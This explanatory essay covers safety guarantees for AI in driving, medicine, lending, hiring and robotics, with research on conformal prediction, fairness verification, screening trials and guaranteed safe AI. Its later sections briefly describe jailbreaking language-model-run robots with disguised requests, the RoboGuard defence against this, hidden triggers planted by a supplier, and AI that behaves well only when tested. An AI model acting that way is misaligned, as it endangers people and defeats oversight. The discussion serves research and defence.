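Many designs rely on a person as the last layer of protection. The guard in the braking example reacts in half a second, but a 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from automation. That delay would increase the minimum gap from 33.75 to about 100 metres. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let drivers in a simulator take over in their own time, the median was about 4.6 seconds for those watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading, and the slowest took more than 25. Drivers can also take hold of the wheel before they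 understand the traffic around them.

These drivers were in an experiment, and the car told them when to take over. In ordinary use, people have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens. Accident investigators found that the safety operator in the Uber car had been looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. A more reliable AI worsens a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: automation leaves people with the rare, hard cases and takes away the daily practice that would prepare them.

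Even trained pilots can fail when they have to take over from an automatic system. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew pulled its nose up until it stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Pilots have also had to correct errors by an aircraft's own protective systems. On a Qantas flight in 2008, a faulty unit sent false readings to the computers that protect an Airbus A330 from stalling, and they pushed its nose down twice. More than 100 people were injured, some seriously, but the crew regained control and landed in Western Australia.

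## What can be guaranteed when the decision is about a person?

For decisions about patients, borrowers, job applicants and benefit claimants, guarantees are mainly statistical and cover groups rather than individuals. These decisions lack most of what made proofs about cars possible. Mistakes can also be harder to notice. When faulty readings made the Qantas aircraft's computers push its nose down, the crew could feel at once that something was wrong. A loan officer who follows bad advice and refuses a reliable borrower gets no such signal, because the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank never learns that they would have repaid.

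### What is missing

When an AI decides about a person, there are no equations of motion from which to compute a reachable set or a recovery region. There may also be no safe fallback, because refusing a loan or withholding a drug can do harm.

People may also disagree about the right answer, or measure something else in its place. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A test of how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

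Sometimes it takes years to find out whether a decision was right. A cancer missed on a mammogram may not be discovered for two years, and by then the clinic may be using newer software.

Some outcomes are never observed. Suppose a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. The default rate among borrowers is 5%, but among all applicants it could be anything from 3% to 43%, depending on how many of the other 400 would have defaulted. If a network refuses everyone from one district for no good reason, the bank's records will never contain a case that exposes the mistake. Likewise, an employer sees only the work of the people it hired, and a benefits agency that investigates only suspicious claims will find fraud only among those.

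In a hospital, treatment can hide whether a prediction was correct. If software flags a patient and doctors then treat them successfully, the warning may look like a false alarm. A bank can learn more by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though some of them won't repay, but a hospital can't withhold a treatment that works to test a prediction.

### Conformal prediction with 99 patients

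*Conformal prediction* turns any model's predictions into ranges with a known chance of containing the right answer. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. To get ranges that are right 90% of the time, a statistician can proceed as follows:

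1. Train a model on one group of patients. Any kind of model will do.
2. Take 99 other patients with recorded outcomes, and calculate how far off the model's prediction was for each.
3. Sort the 99 errors and pick the 90th smallest. Say it is 6 mmHg, in the usual unit of blood pressure.
4. For a new patient, give the prediction plus or minus 6. If the model predicts a fall of 12, the range is 6 to 18.

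If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in exactly those cases the range contains the true value. This holds for any model and any distribution of the data, but a very inaccurate model will produce ranges too wide to be useful.

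For $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the rule picks the error at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, in the sorted list of errors. A 90% range therefore needs at least nine cases, and a 99.9% range at least 999. With fewer cases, that position is past the end of the list, and the only valid range is unlimited.

For a diagnosis, the method returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of a range. The error can be one minus the probability the network assigned to the correct diagnosis. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis the network considers at least 20% probable.

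The 90% is also an average over all the groups of 99 patients the hospital might have picked. The true coverage varies from group to group, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. If the hospital wants to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%, which is the two-part kind of claim described at the start, it should use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th.

### An average over everybody

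Suppose the ranges are right for 95% of the patients in a large majority, and for only 45% of the patients in the remaining tenth. Overall coverage is then

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$$

so the guarantee holds, even though the ranges are wrong more often than right for the minority. Barber and colleagues point out that coverage could even be zero for patients under 25, as long as older patients make up for it.

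Each patient would rather have a guarantee for people exactly like them. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can promise this without further assumptions. Let $X$ be a patient's measurements, $Y$ the outcome and $C(X)$ the range. The promise would be that

$$\Pr\big[\,Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

for almost every $x$, whatever the distribution of the data. The theorem states that any method that keeps this promise must produce ranges of infinite average length, except at values of $x$ that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. Body weight measured to the last decimal never recurs exactly. The calibration data then contain nobody identical to the new patient. For all the data show, people identical to this patient might respond quite differently from everyone slightly heavier or lighter, and only an unlimited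 range allows for that.

If similar patients respond similarly, as most doctors would assume, statisticians with enough data can get close to individual coverage. But the guarantee then depends on an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm.

A more modest aim is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. The simple way to achieve it is to give everybody a 99.5% range. Even if all the misses fell within one such group, they would affect 0.5% of all patients, and so at most 5% of that group. But 99.5% ranges can be extremely wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method meeting this aim for every possible group can make them substantially narrower.

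The practical remedy is to choose the groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. The 99 calibration patients in the example would include about ten from the badly served minority. That is barely enough, and the range for this group would have to be as wide as the largest error among the ten. Each further group needs its own calibration cases, and people belong to many groups at once. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million combinations. Barber and colleagues also studied coverage for groups of similar patients, and found that what this requires depends on how complex the collection of groups is. Statisticians are still working on such compromises, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews several of them.

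### When the patients change

Conformal prediction fails under distribution shift because a new patient's error is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the minority in the example grows from a tenth of the patients to half, overall coverage drops from 90% to 70%.

Calibrating each group separately would prevent this fall, since each group would keep its own 90%. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighting the calibration cases can also correct for a changed mix of patients, much as importance sampling weights simulated crashes. Neither remedy helps if the same measurements come to mean something different, for example because doctors start ordering a blood test for healthier patients.

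The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse in use than its developer had reported. Epic, an American company that sells electronic health records, built it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was developed on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when it was independently tested. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

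One measure of Epic's sepsis prediction model is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic's documents put this probability at 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The American health institute NHLBI reports that the model sent alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct.

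Some of this comes from how the model was tested, not only from a change of patients. The researchers left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* explains. A model that "predicts" sepsis in someone who is already receiving antibiotics looks better than it is. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers grants that Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls its definition, based on billing codes, imprecise. One health system's result may not carry over to others, but any of those hospitals with sepsis records could have run a similar check before switching the alerts on. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was changing its definition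 of sepsis and now recommended training the model on each hospital's own patients.

### Leaving hard cases to people

A system can also abstain when its prediction is uncertain and pass the case to a person. Conformal prediction seems well suited to this. Suppose a benefits agency applies it to 1,000 claims with 90% coverage. For 600 claims it returns a single answer, "eligible" or "not eligible", and for the other 400 it returns both. The agency automates the first 600 decisions and gives the other 400 to caseworkers.

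The agency's 90% guarantee does not apply to the automated decisions alone. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so all the misses fall among the 600 automated decisions. If there are 100 misses, one in six of those decisions is wrong. A claimant who gets an automatic refusal has a weaker guarantee than the 90% suggests.

The agency can instead test the automated decisions directly. By the 3/p rule, finding no errors in 300 of them supports the conclusion that fewer than 1% are wrong. Since the system abstains on 40% of claims, the agency needs about 500 claims with known answers to get 300 automated decisions.

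This approach requires human work, and people get the harder cases. If caseworkers take half an hour over each of the 400 claims, that adds up to 200 hours per 1,000 claims. If they get 10% of them wrong and the system gets 1% of the other 600 wrong, there are 46 errors in total, 40 of them made by caseworkers. A more cautious system sends more cases to people, which may or may not reduce the total number of errors.

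Abstention can also affect groups unequally. Erik Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that abstaining on uncertain cases can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. A model trained on few examples from a minority may also refer more of that group's members to human review, which is slower.

### Which kind of fairness?

A bank could write a specification for fairness and check its network against it, as an engineer checks the car's distance rule. But fairness can reasonably be specified in several ways, and some of them are incompatible.

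Suppose a model flags applicants who it predicts will default. The *base rate* $p$ is the share of a group who would really default. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who would default, and the *miss rate* is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag. The *false positive rate* is the share of reliable people whom it wrongly flags. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out that these four numbers obey

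$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot(1-\text{miss rate})$$

It follows from counting. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a model with a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged (70%) | 350 | 140 |
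| All flagged (defaulters are 70% of these) | 500 | 200 |
| Reliable people flagged | 150 | 60 |
| All reliable people | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Flagged people default at the same rate in both groups, and the model misses the same share of defaulters in each. But people who would repay are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in one group as in the other.

The bank could lower the false positive rate to 7.5% in the first group too. If it kept the precision at 70%, the miss rate in that group would rise from 30% to 82.5%. If it kept the miss rate at 30%, the precision would have to rise to 90%, and a flag would then be stronger evidence against a member of the first group than against a member of the second. When base rates differ, a model that makes mistakes can't equalise all three measures across the groups, except in trivial cases such as never flagging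 a reliable person.

This was the central issue in a public argument about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The maker replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true. The base rates are also open to dispute, because the data record arrests, and the police do not catch everyone equally often.

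Someone has to choose a specification before anything can be proved. That choice requires deciding whose mistakes matter more, and a verifier cannot make that decision.

### Proving that a protected attribute makes no difference

Existing verifiers mostly address *individual fairness*, which in its simplest form requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, get the same decision. This is a worst-case property of the network alone, so bound propagation applies.

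Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, illustrate this with a tiny hiring network that takes an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and up to five years of experience. That gives 30 possible pairs of a woman and a man who are otherwise identical. The tool bounds the network's output for all the women, then for all the men. If both ranges lie above the hiring threshold, or both below, every pair gets equal treatment. For all 30 pairs together, the ranges are too wide to tell, so the tool splits the pairs by interview score. At scores of 4 and 5, both ranges lie above the threshold, which certifies 12 pairs, or 40%. The tool keeps splitting the rest and finds one counterexample, in which the woman and the man both have a score of 1 and three years of experience, but the network would hire only the woman.

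An ordinary robustness verifier is badly suited to this because it would try to prove that everybody in the set gets the same decision, while an employer needs a network that hires some applicants and rejects others.

Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks that predict responses to bank marketing, credit risk, income or reoffending. The networks had 6 to 20 input features and up to 10,000 hidden neurons. The tool certified between 19% and 99.8% of the possible inputs, taking at most about eight minutes per network. But it found counterexamples in all 32, so it proved none of them fair for everyone. Certification seems to suffer more from extra features than from extra neurons. The network with 10,000 neurons had only six features, and the tool certified 97.6% of its possible inputs in under two minutes. For a network with 128 neurons and 13 features, it certified 19% and left the rest undecided.

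This was a clear advance on the earlier tool from *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022), which was tested on 25 networks. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, that tool certified less than 1% of the inputs for most networks. Banks also use *tree ensembles*, which combine many small decision trees. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents a method that gives upper and lower bounds on the share of unfair cases for these models. A user can stop the method at any time.

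These percentages are shares of possible inputs, not of people. The credit-risk networks accept more than 435 trillion different inputs, while the dataset describes 1,000 applicants. No bank will ever see most of these inputs, so certifying 58% of them could cover nearly all real customers or very few. Kim and colleagues note that their method could take the real distribution of inputs into account.

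Some researchers try to remove unfairness instead of just measuring it. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, adjust a trained network so that fairness provably holds around a chosen list of people. Beyond that list there is no proof, but unfair cases across the full datasets fell by an average of about 96%, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts with a network already proven fair for all inputs and trains it in a way meant to preserve that property. Ordinary training on a law school dataset produced violations in more than 74% of cases.

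Deleting gender from the inputs is a much easier way to satisfy this specification, because the network then receives identical inputs for each pair and treats them identically. It can still disadvantage women by penalising career breaks or part-time work, and the proof would remain valid. In medicine the specification may be wrong, since sex affects the risk of many diseases. The proofs are most useful where a protected attribute has to stay in the data but must not change the decision, and for finding counterexamples, which are unfair under this definition however rare they are.

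### A randomised trial

A randomised trial can establish whether people are better off when a system helps to decide, which none of the methods above can do. It requires no equations and little agreement about how the software works. The strongest example so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening.

Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or the normal one, then waited two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026)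 reports the final results. The detection rates and workload below come from an earlier analysis summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
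| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The interval stayed just below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance for counting AI support as no worse. So the trial supports the claim that AI support is not much worse on this measure. It has not shown that AI support prevents interval cancers, because chance could easily explain the difference. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, from an expert panel, also notes that the reduction is not statistically significant.

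The higher share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening rather than from the 0.2 fewer per 1,000 diagnosed later. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

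Even so, the trial is much better evidence than an accuracy figure for the software, because it tested radiologists and the software working together on women who came for ordinary screening. However, it tested only version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good in practice. Repeating the trial to confirm this would take another two years of follow-up, and another version may be out by then.

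### Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Organisations often promise that a person will check each automated decision. The check works only if the person notices when the software is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it conflicts with other evidence.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested how well people catch an AI's errors in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 82% to about 46%. Even they caught fewer than half of the errors, which makes such review a weak safeguard. The experiment used planted errors and compared good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice, so it doesn't give the rate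 of such mistakes in a clinic.

Training may not solve the problem. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which erroneous advice misled physicians even after training in AI literacy. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez calls the evidence of harm limited because it comes from single studies or weak designs. The colonoscopy study is a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot rule out that other changes in the clinics caused the decline.

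People can also overrule correct advice. In another trial in the review, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, hardly better than the 74% scored by those without it. The model alone scored 92%. Suppose software is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but overturns 3% of its correct decisions. The reviewer removes 2.5 percentage points of error and adds 2.85, so the final error rate is 5.35%, slightly higher than with no review.

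MASAI is evidence on the other side, because radiologists using software did better than two radiologists alone, at least in finding cancers. The radiologists still read every mammogram rather than approving a finished decision. Review probably works better when reviewers have their own evidence and the time to use it, but Sánchez found no study that tests this directly.

### Laws that require a person

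Besides the EU's AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation has since 2018 given people in Europe a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include explicit consent. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the score.

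California adopted a similar rule for workers on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker must get written notice and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and courts can also award damages and legal fees.

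The law is narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new Californian law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

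SB 947 guarantees workers a procedure but sets no limit on how often the software or the reviewer may be wrong. It also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse scanner loses half of an employee's scans, both the software's output and the records the reviewer checks will show low productivity. The law also allows more independent checks, such as personnel files, witness interviews or the work itself, but does not require them.

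Much will depend on the word "primarily", which the law does not define, as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out. A manager who glances at a score before dismissing someone may sincerely believe they made the decision themselves. But in a civil action over the human-review rules, once it is clear that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

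## Can guarantees cover large general-purpose models?

Each system described so far does one job. A braking network outputs an acceleration and a sepsis model outputs a score, so engineers know in advance what kind of output to check. *Foundation models* are large networks that learn from broad data, such as much of the public internet, and can then perform many tasks. The best known are language models, which write text and computer code. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs movements for a machine.

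### Planners and drivers

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars, and another 246 metres two days later, along routes that Anthropic's language model Claude had planned. NASA's engineers gave Claude images and slope data from orbit, and it returned a series of waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables.

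Other companies are putting such models into the machine itself. In January 2026, Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind announced they would combine DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models with Atlas, a humanoid robot for factory work. That month Nvidia presented Alpamayo, a driving model with about 10 billion parameters. It turns camera images into a path for the car and an explanation in words. Nvidia expects carmakers to derive smaller models from it rather than run it in the car. Siemens sells a language-model assistant that writes programs for industrial controllers.

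Engineers had time to examine the short list of waypoints that the rover's model produced. A vision-language-action model can send a robot many small movement commands per second, too fast for anyone to review.

### Why the earlier proofs do not carry over

Size is the obvious obstacle. Verifiers already struggle with vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters, and Alpamayo has more than 100,000 times as many. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, calls even a model with a few billion parameters "wildly larger than formal verification tools can usefully verify".

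Faster verifiers would not be enough, because it is unclear what they should prove. Local robustness makes sense for photographs, since two images that look the same should get the same label. But the instructions "cross the aisle before the forklift passes" and "cross the aisle after the forklift passes" differ by only one word, and a robot that responded identically to both would be dangerous even though it was locally robust. An engineer also cannot describe the permitted inputs by a range for each number, as with the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has $10^{100}$ possible instructions of 20 pieces, and neighbouring ones can require opposite actions.

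A language model's output is also hard to verify, because the model writes one word piece at a time and takes each piece as input for the next. A plan of 300 pieces takes 300 runs of the network, usually with a random choice at every step, and a proof would have to cover every possible text.

Even with unlimited computing power, somebody would still have to define what counts as a correct answer. Countless plans would satisfy the instruction "Tidy the workshop", and nobody can write down what they have in common. Listing what a plan must not include, such as leaving a saw running, is much easier. Such a rule concerns the plan and the workshop, so an engineer can check it without looking inside the network.

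### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Suppose a language model writes plans for a warehouse robot, and the robot may enter the loading bay only when a light is green. In *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, the rule is

$$\mathbf G(\text{enter} \Rightarrow \text{green})$$

where $\mathbf G$ means "at every step". A short program can go through the plan and test the formula at each step. The work depends on the length of the plan and the complexity of the rule, while the number of parameters in the model makes no difference. If the plan breaks the rule at step seven, the program can report this and the model can try again.

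The same approach works for other outputs. When a model writes code for a controller, a verifier can examine the code. When it recommends a *setpoint*, the value that an industrial controller should hold, a few lines of code can enforce limits, for example by rejecting any furnace temperature outside 820 to 860°C or more than 5 degrees from the current one. An engineer could prove those lines correct in an afternoon. The check protects the furnace better than the product, because a temperature within the limits might still ruin the batch.

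A checker also needs correct facts. It can enforce the rule about the light only if something reports the light's colour correctly. If the model outputs movements instead of a plan, the checker can only test whether the next movement is physically safe, which is the job of a runtime guard. Alpamayo's explanations do not remove this difficulty, because a checker that approved the sentence "slowing for the cyclist" would still have to confirm that the path slows the car.

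### An agenda for whole systems

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) extends this approach from single outputs to complete machines. It argues that the foundation model should propose things that other components can check, so that safety does not depend on proving the model correct.

A drone looking for a place to land illustrates the design by Zheng and colleagues. Learned perception turns the camera images into a *symbolic world model*, an explicit list of objects, positions and relations, such as a flat roof four metres wide with two people near its edge. A contract for each connection between components states what the information means, how uncertain it is and when it is valid. Outside those conditions, the component must report "unknown" rather than guess. A planner chooses a site from the list, and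 a verifier can check the choice against rules about people and roofs, which would be impossible with rules about pixels. During the landing, a guard can hand control to a simpler controller with a safety proof. They describe this as separating capability from authority.

As in the emergency braking example, contracts also limit how much evidence must be produced again after an update. That would be especially valuable for foundation models, whose makers replace them every few months.

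Most of the difficulty now lies in producing the list, because neither a planner nor a guard can protect a person whom perception has missed. Zheng and colleagues treat this gap between the images, the list and the physical scene as one of four open problems. Another is how to combine proofs, test results and field data into one claim about the whole system, and they warn against merging this evidence into a single confidence score. The other two are how to keep a safety argument valid while the models and the surroundings change, and how to turn informal requirements into precise ones.

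The paper suggests starting with tasks in which a program can check the answer, such as translating code from one language to another, and moving on to whole machines later. It leaves proofs about unrestricted general-purpose models until last and does not treat them as necessary for safe use. Because the paper is a research plan, it gives arguments for the design but no measurements of how well it works.

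### Robots under attack

A robot that takes orders in plain language is open to misuse by anyone who can talk to it. In 2024, Alexander Robey and colleagues used disguised requests to make three robotic systems run by language models behave harmfully, including a commercial robot dog.

In 2025 Zachary Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested a defence called RoboGuard. Its operators write general safety rules in English. A separate language model, which never receives the user's messages, turns these rules and a map of the robot's surroundings into temporal logic formulas. An algorithm then checks the robot's plan against the formulas. If they conflict, it looks for a plan that obeys the formulas and keeps as much of the user's request as possible. Under worst-case attacks, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%, and performance on safe tasks did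 not drop.

The 92% rate was measured under deliberate attack, so it is little guide to ordinary use. Since the algorithm guarantees that the final plan obeys the formulas, the remaining failures presumably came from formulas or maps that missed a danger. A safeguard that fails 2.5% of the times it is needed would fall within level 1 of IEC 61508, the least demanding of the four safety integrity levels. That comparison is generous, because attackers can look for gaps in the rules and exploit them repeatedly.

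### When English becomes logic

Another 2025 experiment suggests that rule-based checks depend heavily on who writes the rules. Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun built AgentSpec, which checks AI agents' actions against rules as the agents run. With human-written rules, it prevented all the hazardous actions in tests of simulated robots and kept simulated cars within traffic laws. When OpenAI's o1 model, from 2024, wrote the rules, they caught only about 71% of the robots' hazardous actions and kept the cars within the law in five of eight scenarios. Newer models would probably do better, but when a rule is missing, the checker still approves the hazardous action without warning.

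A formula can also look right and mean something else. Suppose a manager writes "do not enter the loading bay until the light is green". Temporal logic has an operator $\mathbf U$ for "until", so a natural translation is

$$\neg\,\text{enter}\;\;\mathbf U\;\;\text{green}$$

Suppose the light turns green, then red again, and the robot drives in. The formula permits this, because it forbids entry only before the first green light. It also requires the light to turn green eventually, so a robot that waits at a light stuck on red violates it. The manager almost certainly meant the earlier formula, $\mathbf G(\text{enter} \Rightarrow \text{green})$. Both formulas are valid, and a checker would enforce either one without a warning.

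Zheng and colleagues describe how a generated formula can misstate the requirement, omit an important exception, or add an assumption that does not hold for the machine. Some requirements are also too vague to translate as written. For "maintain a safe distance", somebody must first decide how many metres are safe and whether that number changes in the rain.

A verifier can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but not that a formula matches an English sentence, because the sentence has no exact definition to compare the formula with. People have to judge the match, though tools can help. A program could list short sequences that the formula allows, and the manager would notice one in which the robot drives in on red. TARGET, a system that Zheng and colleagues cite, translates traffic rules into a small restricted language and checks the result before generating driving tests. This makes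 mistakes easier to find and lets engineers trace each test back to the law it came from.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees even for AI systems that may become more capable than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the car-following problem, the equations of motion were the world model and the required gap was the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this approach to much larger parts of the world.

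The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that is certain to approach a correct limit as the computer runs for longer. It does not have to prove that nothing will ever go wrong. The world model can also be deliberately imprecise, including probabilities where they are known and giving only limits where they are not.

Their case against relying on tests is strongest for systems that face an opponent. A statistical guarantee holds only for cases from a stated source, and someone trying to cause harm will choose cases from outside it. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A supplier could also plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find by testing. A sufficiently capable system might even detect a test and behave well only then. A worst-case guarantee covers all these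 inputs, however they are chosen.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect distribution shift over time. For example, once people get used to driverless cars, they may drive more aggressively around them.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also worked on that proposal, had made the bolder claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to control AI that surpasses human intelligence. They reasoned that such an AI might outwit any tester but could not do what mathematics or physics rules out. The AI could even write the proofs itself, since a small trusted program can check them. They would extend the idea to hardware, such as chips that work only in one place or stop working after a certain date.

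Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can achieve. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade today. The comparison is stronger evidence for calculation than for formal proof. Bridge engineers also test their steel, add generous safety margins and have bridges inspected, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from theory.

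### Three objections and the replies

Critics concentrate on the phrase "according to the world model." Andrew Dickson, whose critique *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length, objects that proofs apply to symbols and the world is not made of symbols. Before Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had verified that its landing software was free of certain internal errors, but that proof did not rule out a short circuit in the computer or guarantee a safe landing.

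Dickson also argues that a good model is useless without detailed data about the current state of the world, which is often impossible to collect. His third objection is that even with a perfect model and perfect data, someone who receives a machine along with a valid proof has no simple way to tell whether the proof describes that particular machine, with its manufacturing defects and any later changes.

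Defenders reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Like the enlarged reachable sets that verifiers compute, such a model is a *sound over-approximation*. It includes everything the real system might do, so a proof about the model also holds for the real system. The same reply deals with much of the data problem, because the proof needs only limits on the starting state.

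*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot as a case where a simplified model worked. The robot learned in a simulation that represented the contact between ball and rubber by three extra springs, and it beats most amateurs. This shows that a crude model can be useful, but a guarantee would also need a proven limit on the model's error, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has proved one for the springs.

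Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Defenders accept this and suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They also want a monitor that compares predictions with what happens. The guarantee depends on assumptions, and the monitor is there to detect when one of them fails. The objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless, raised by a critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is therefore weak.

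Hatfield-Dodds makes a better objection, which is that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Defenders answer that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down.

### A delivery drone

Whether the replies succeed depends on the specification. Suppose a language model plans routes for a delivery drone, which must stay out of the airspace around an airport. The drone flies at up to 15 m/s over the ground, its guard reacts within a second, and its measured position is at most 5 metres off. In any wind up to 12 m/s it can slow down at 3 m/s² or more. To be sure of stopping in time, the guard has to act when the drone is still

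$$5 + 15 \times 1 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 3} = 57.5$$

metres from the boundary.

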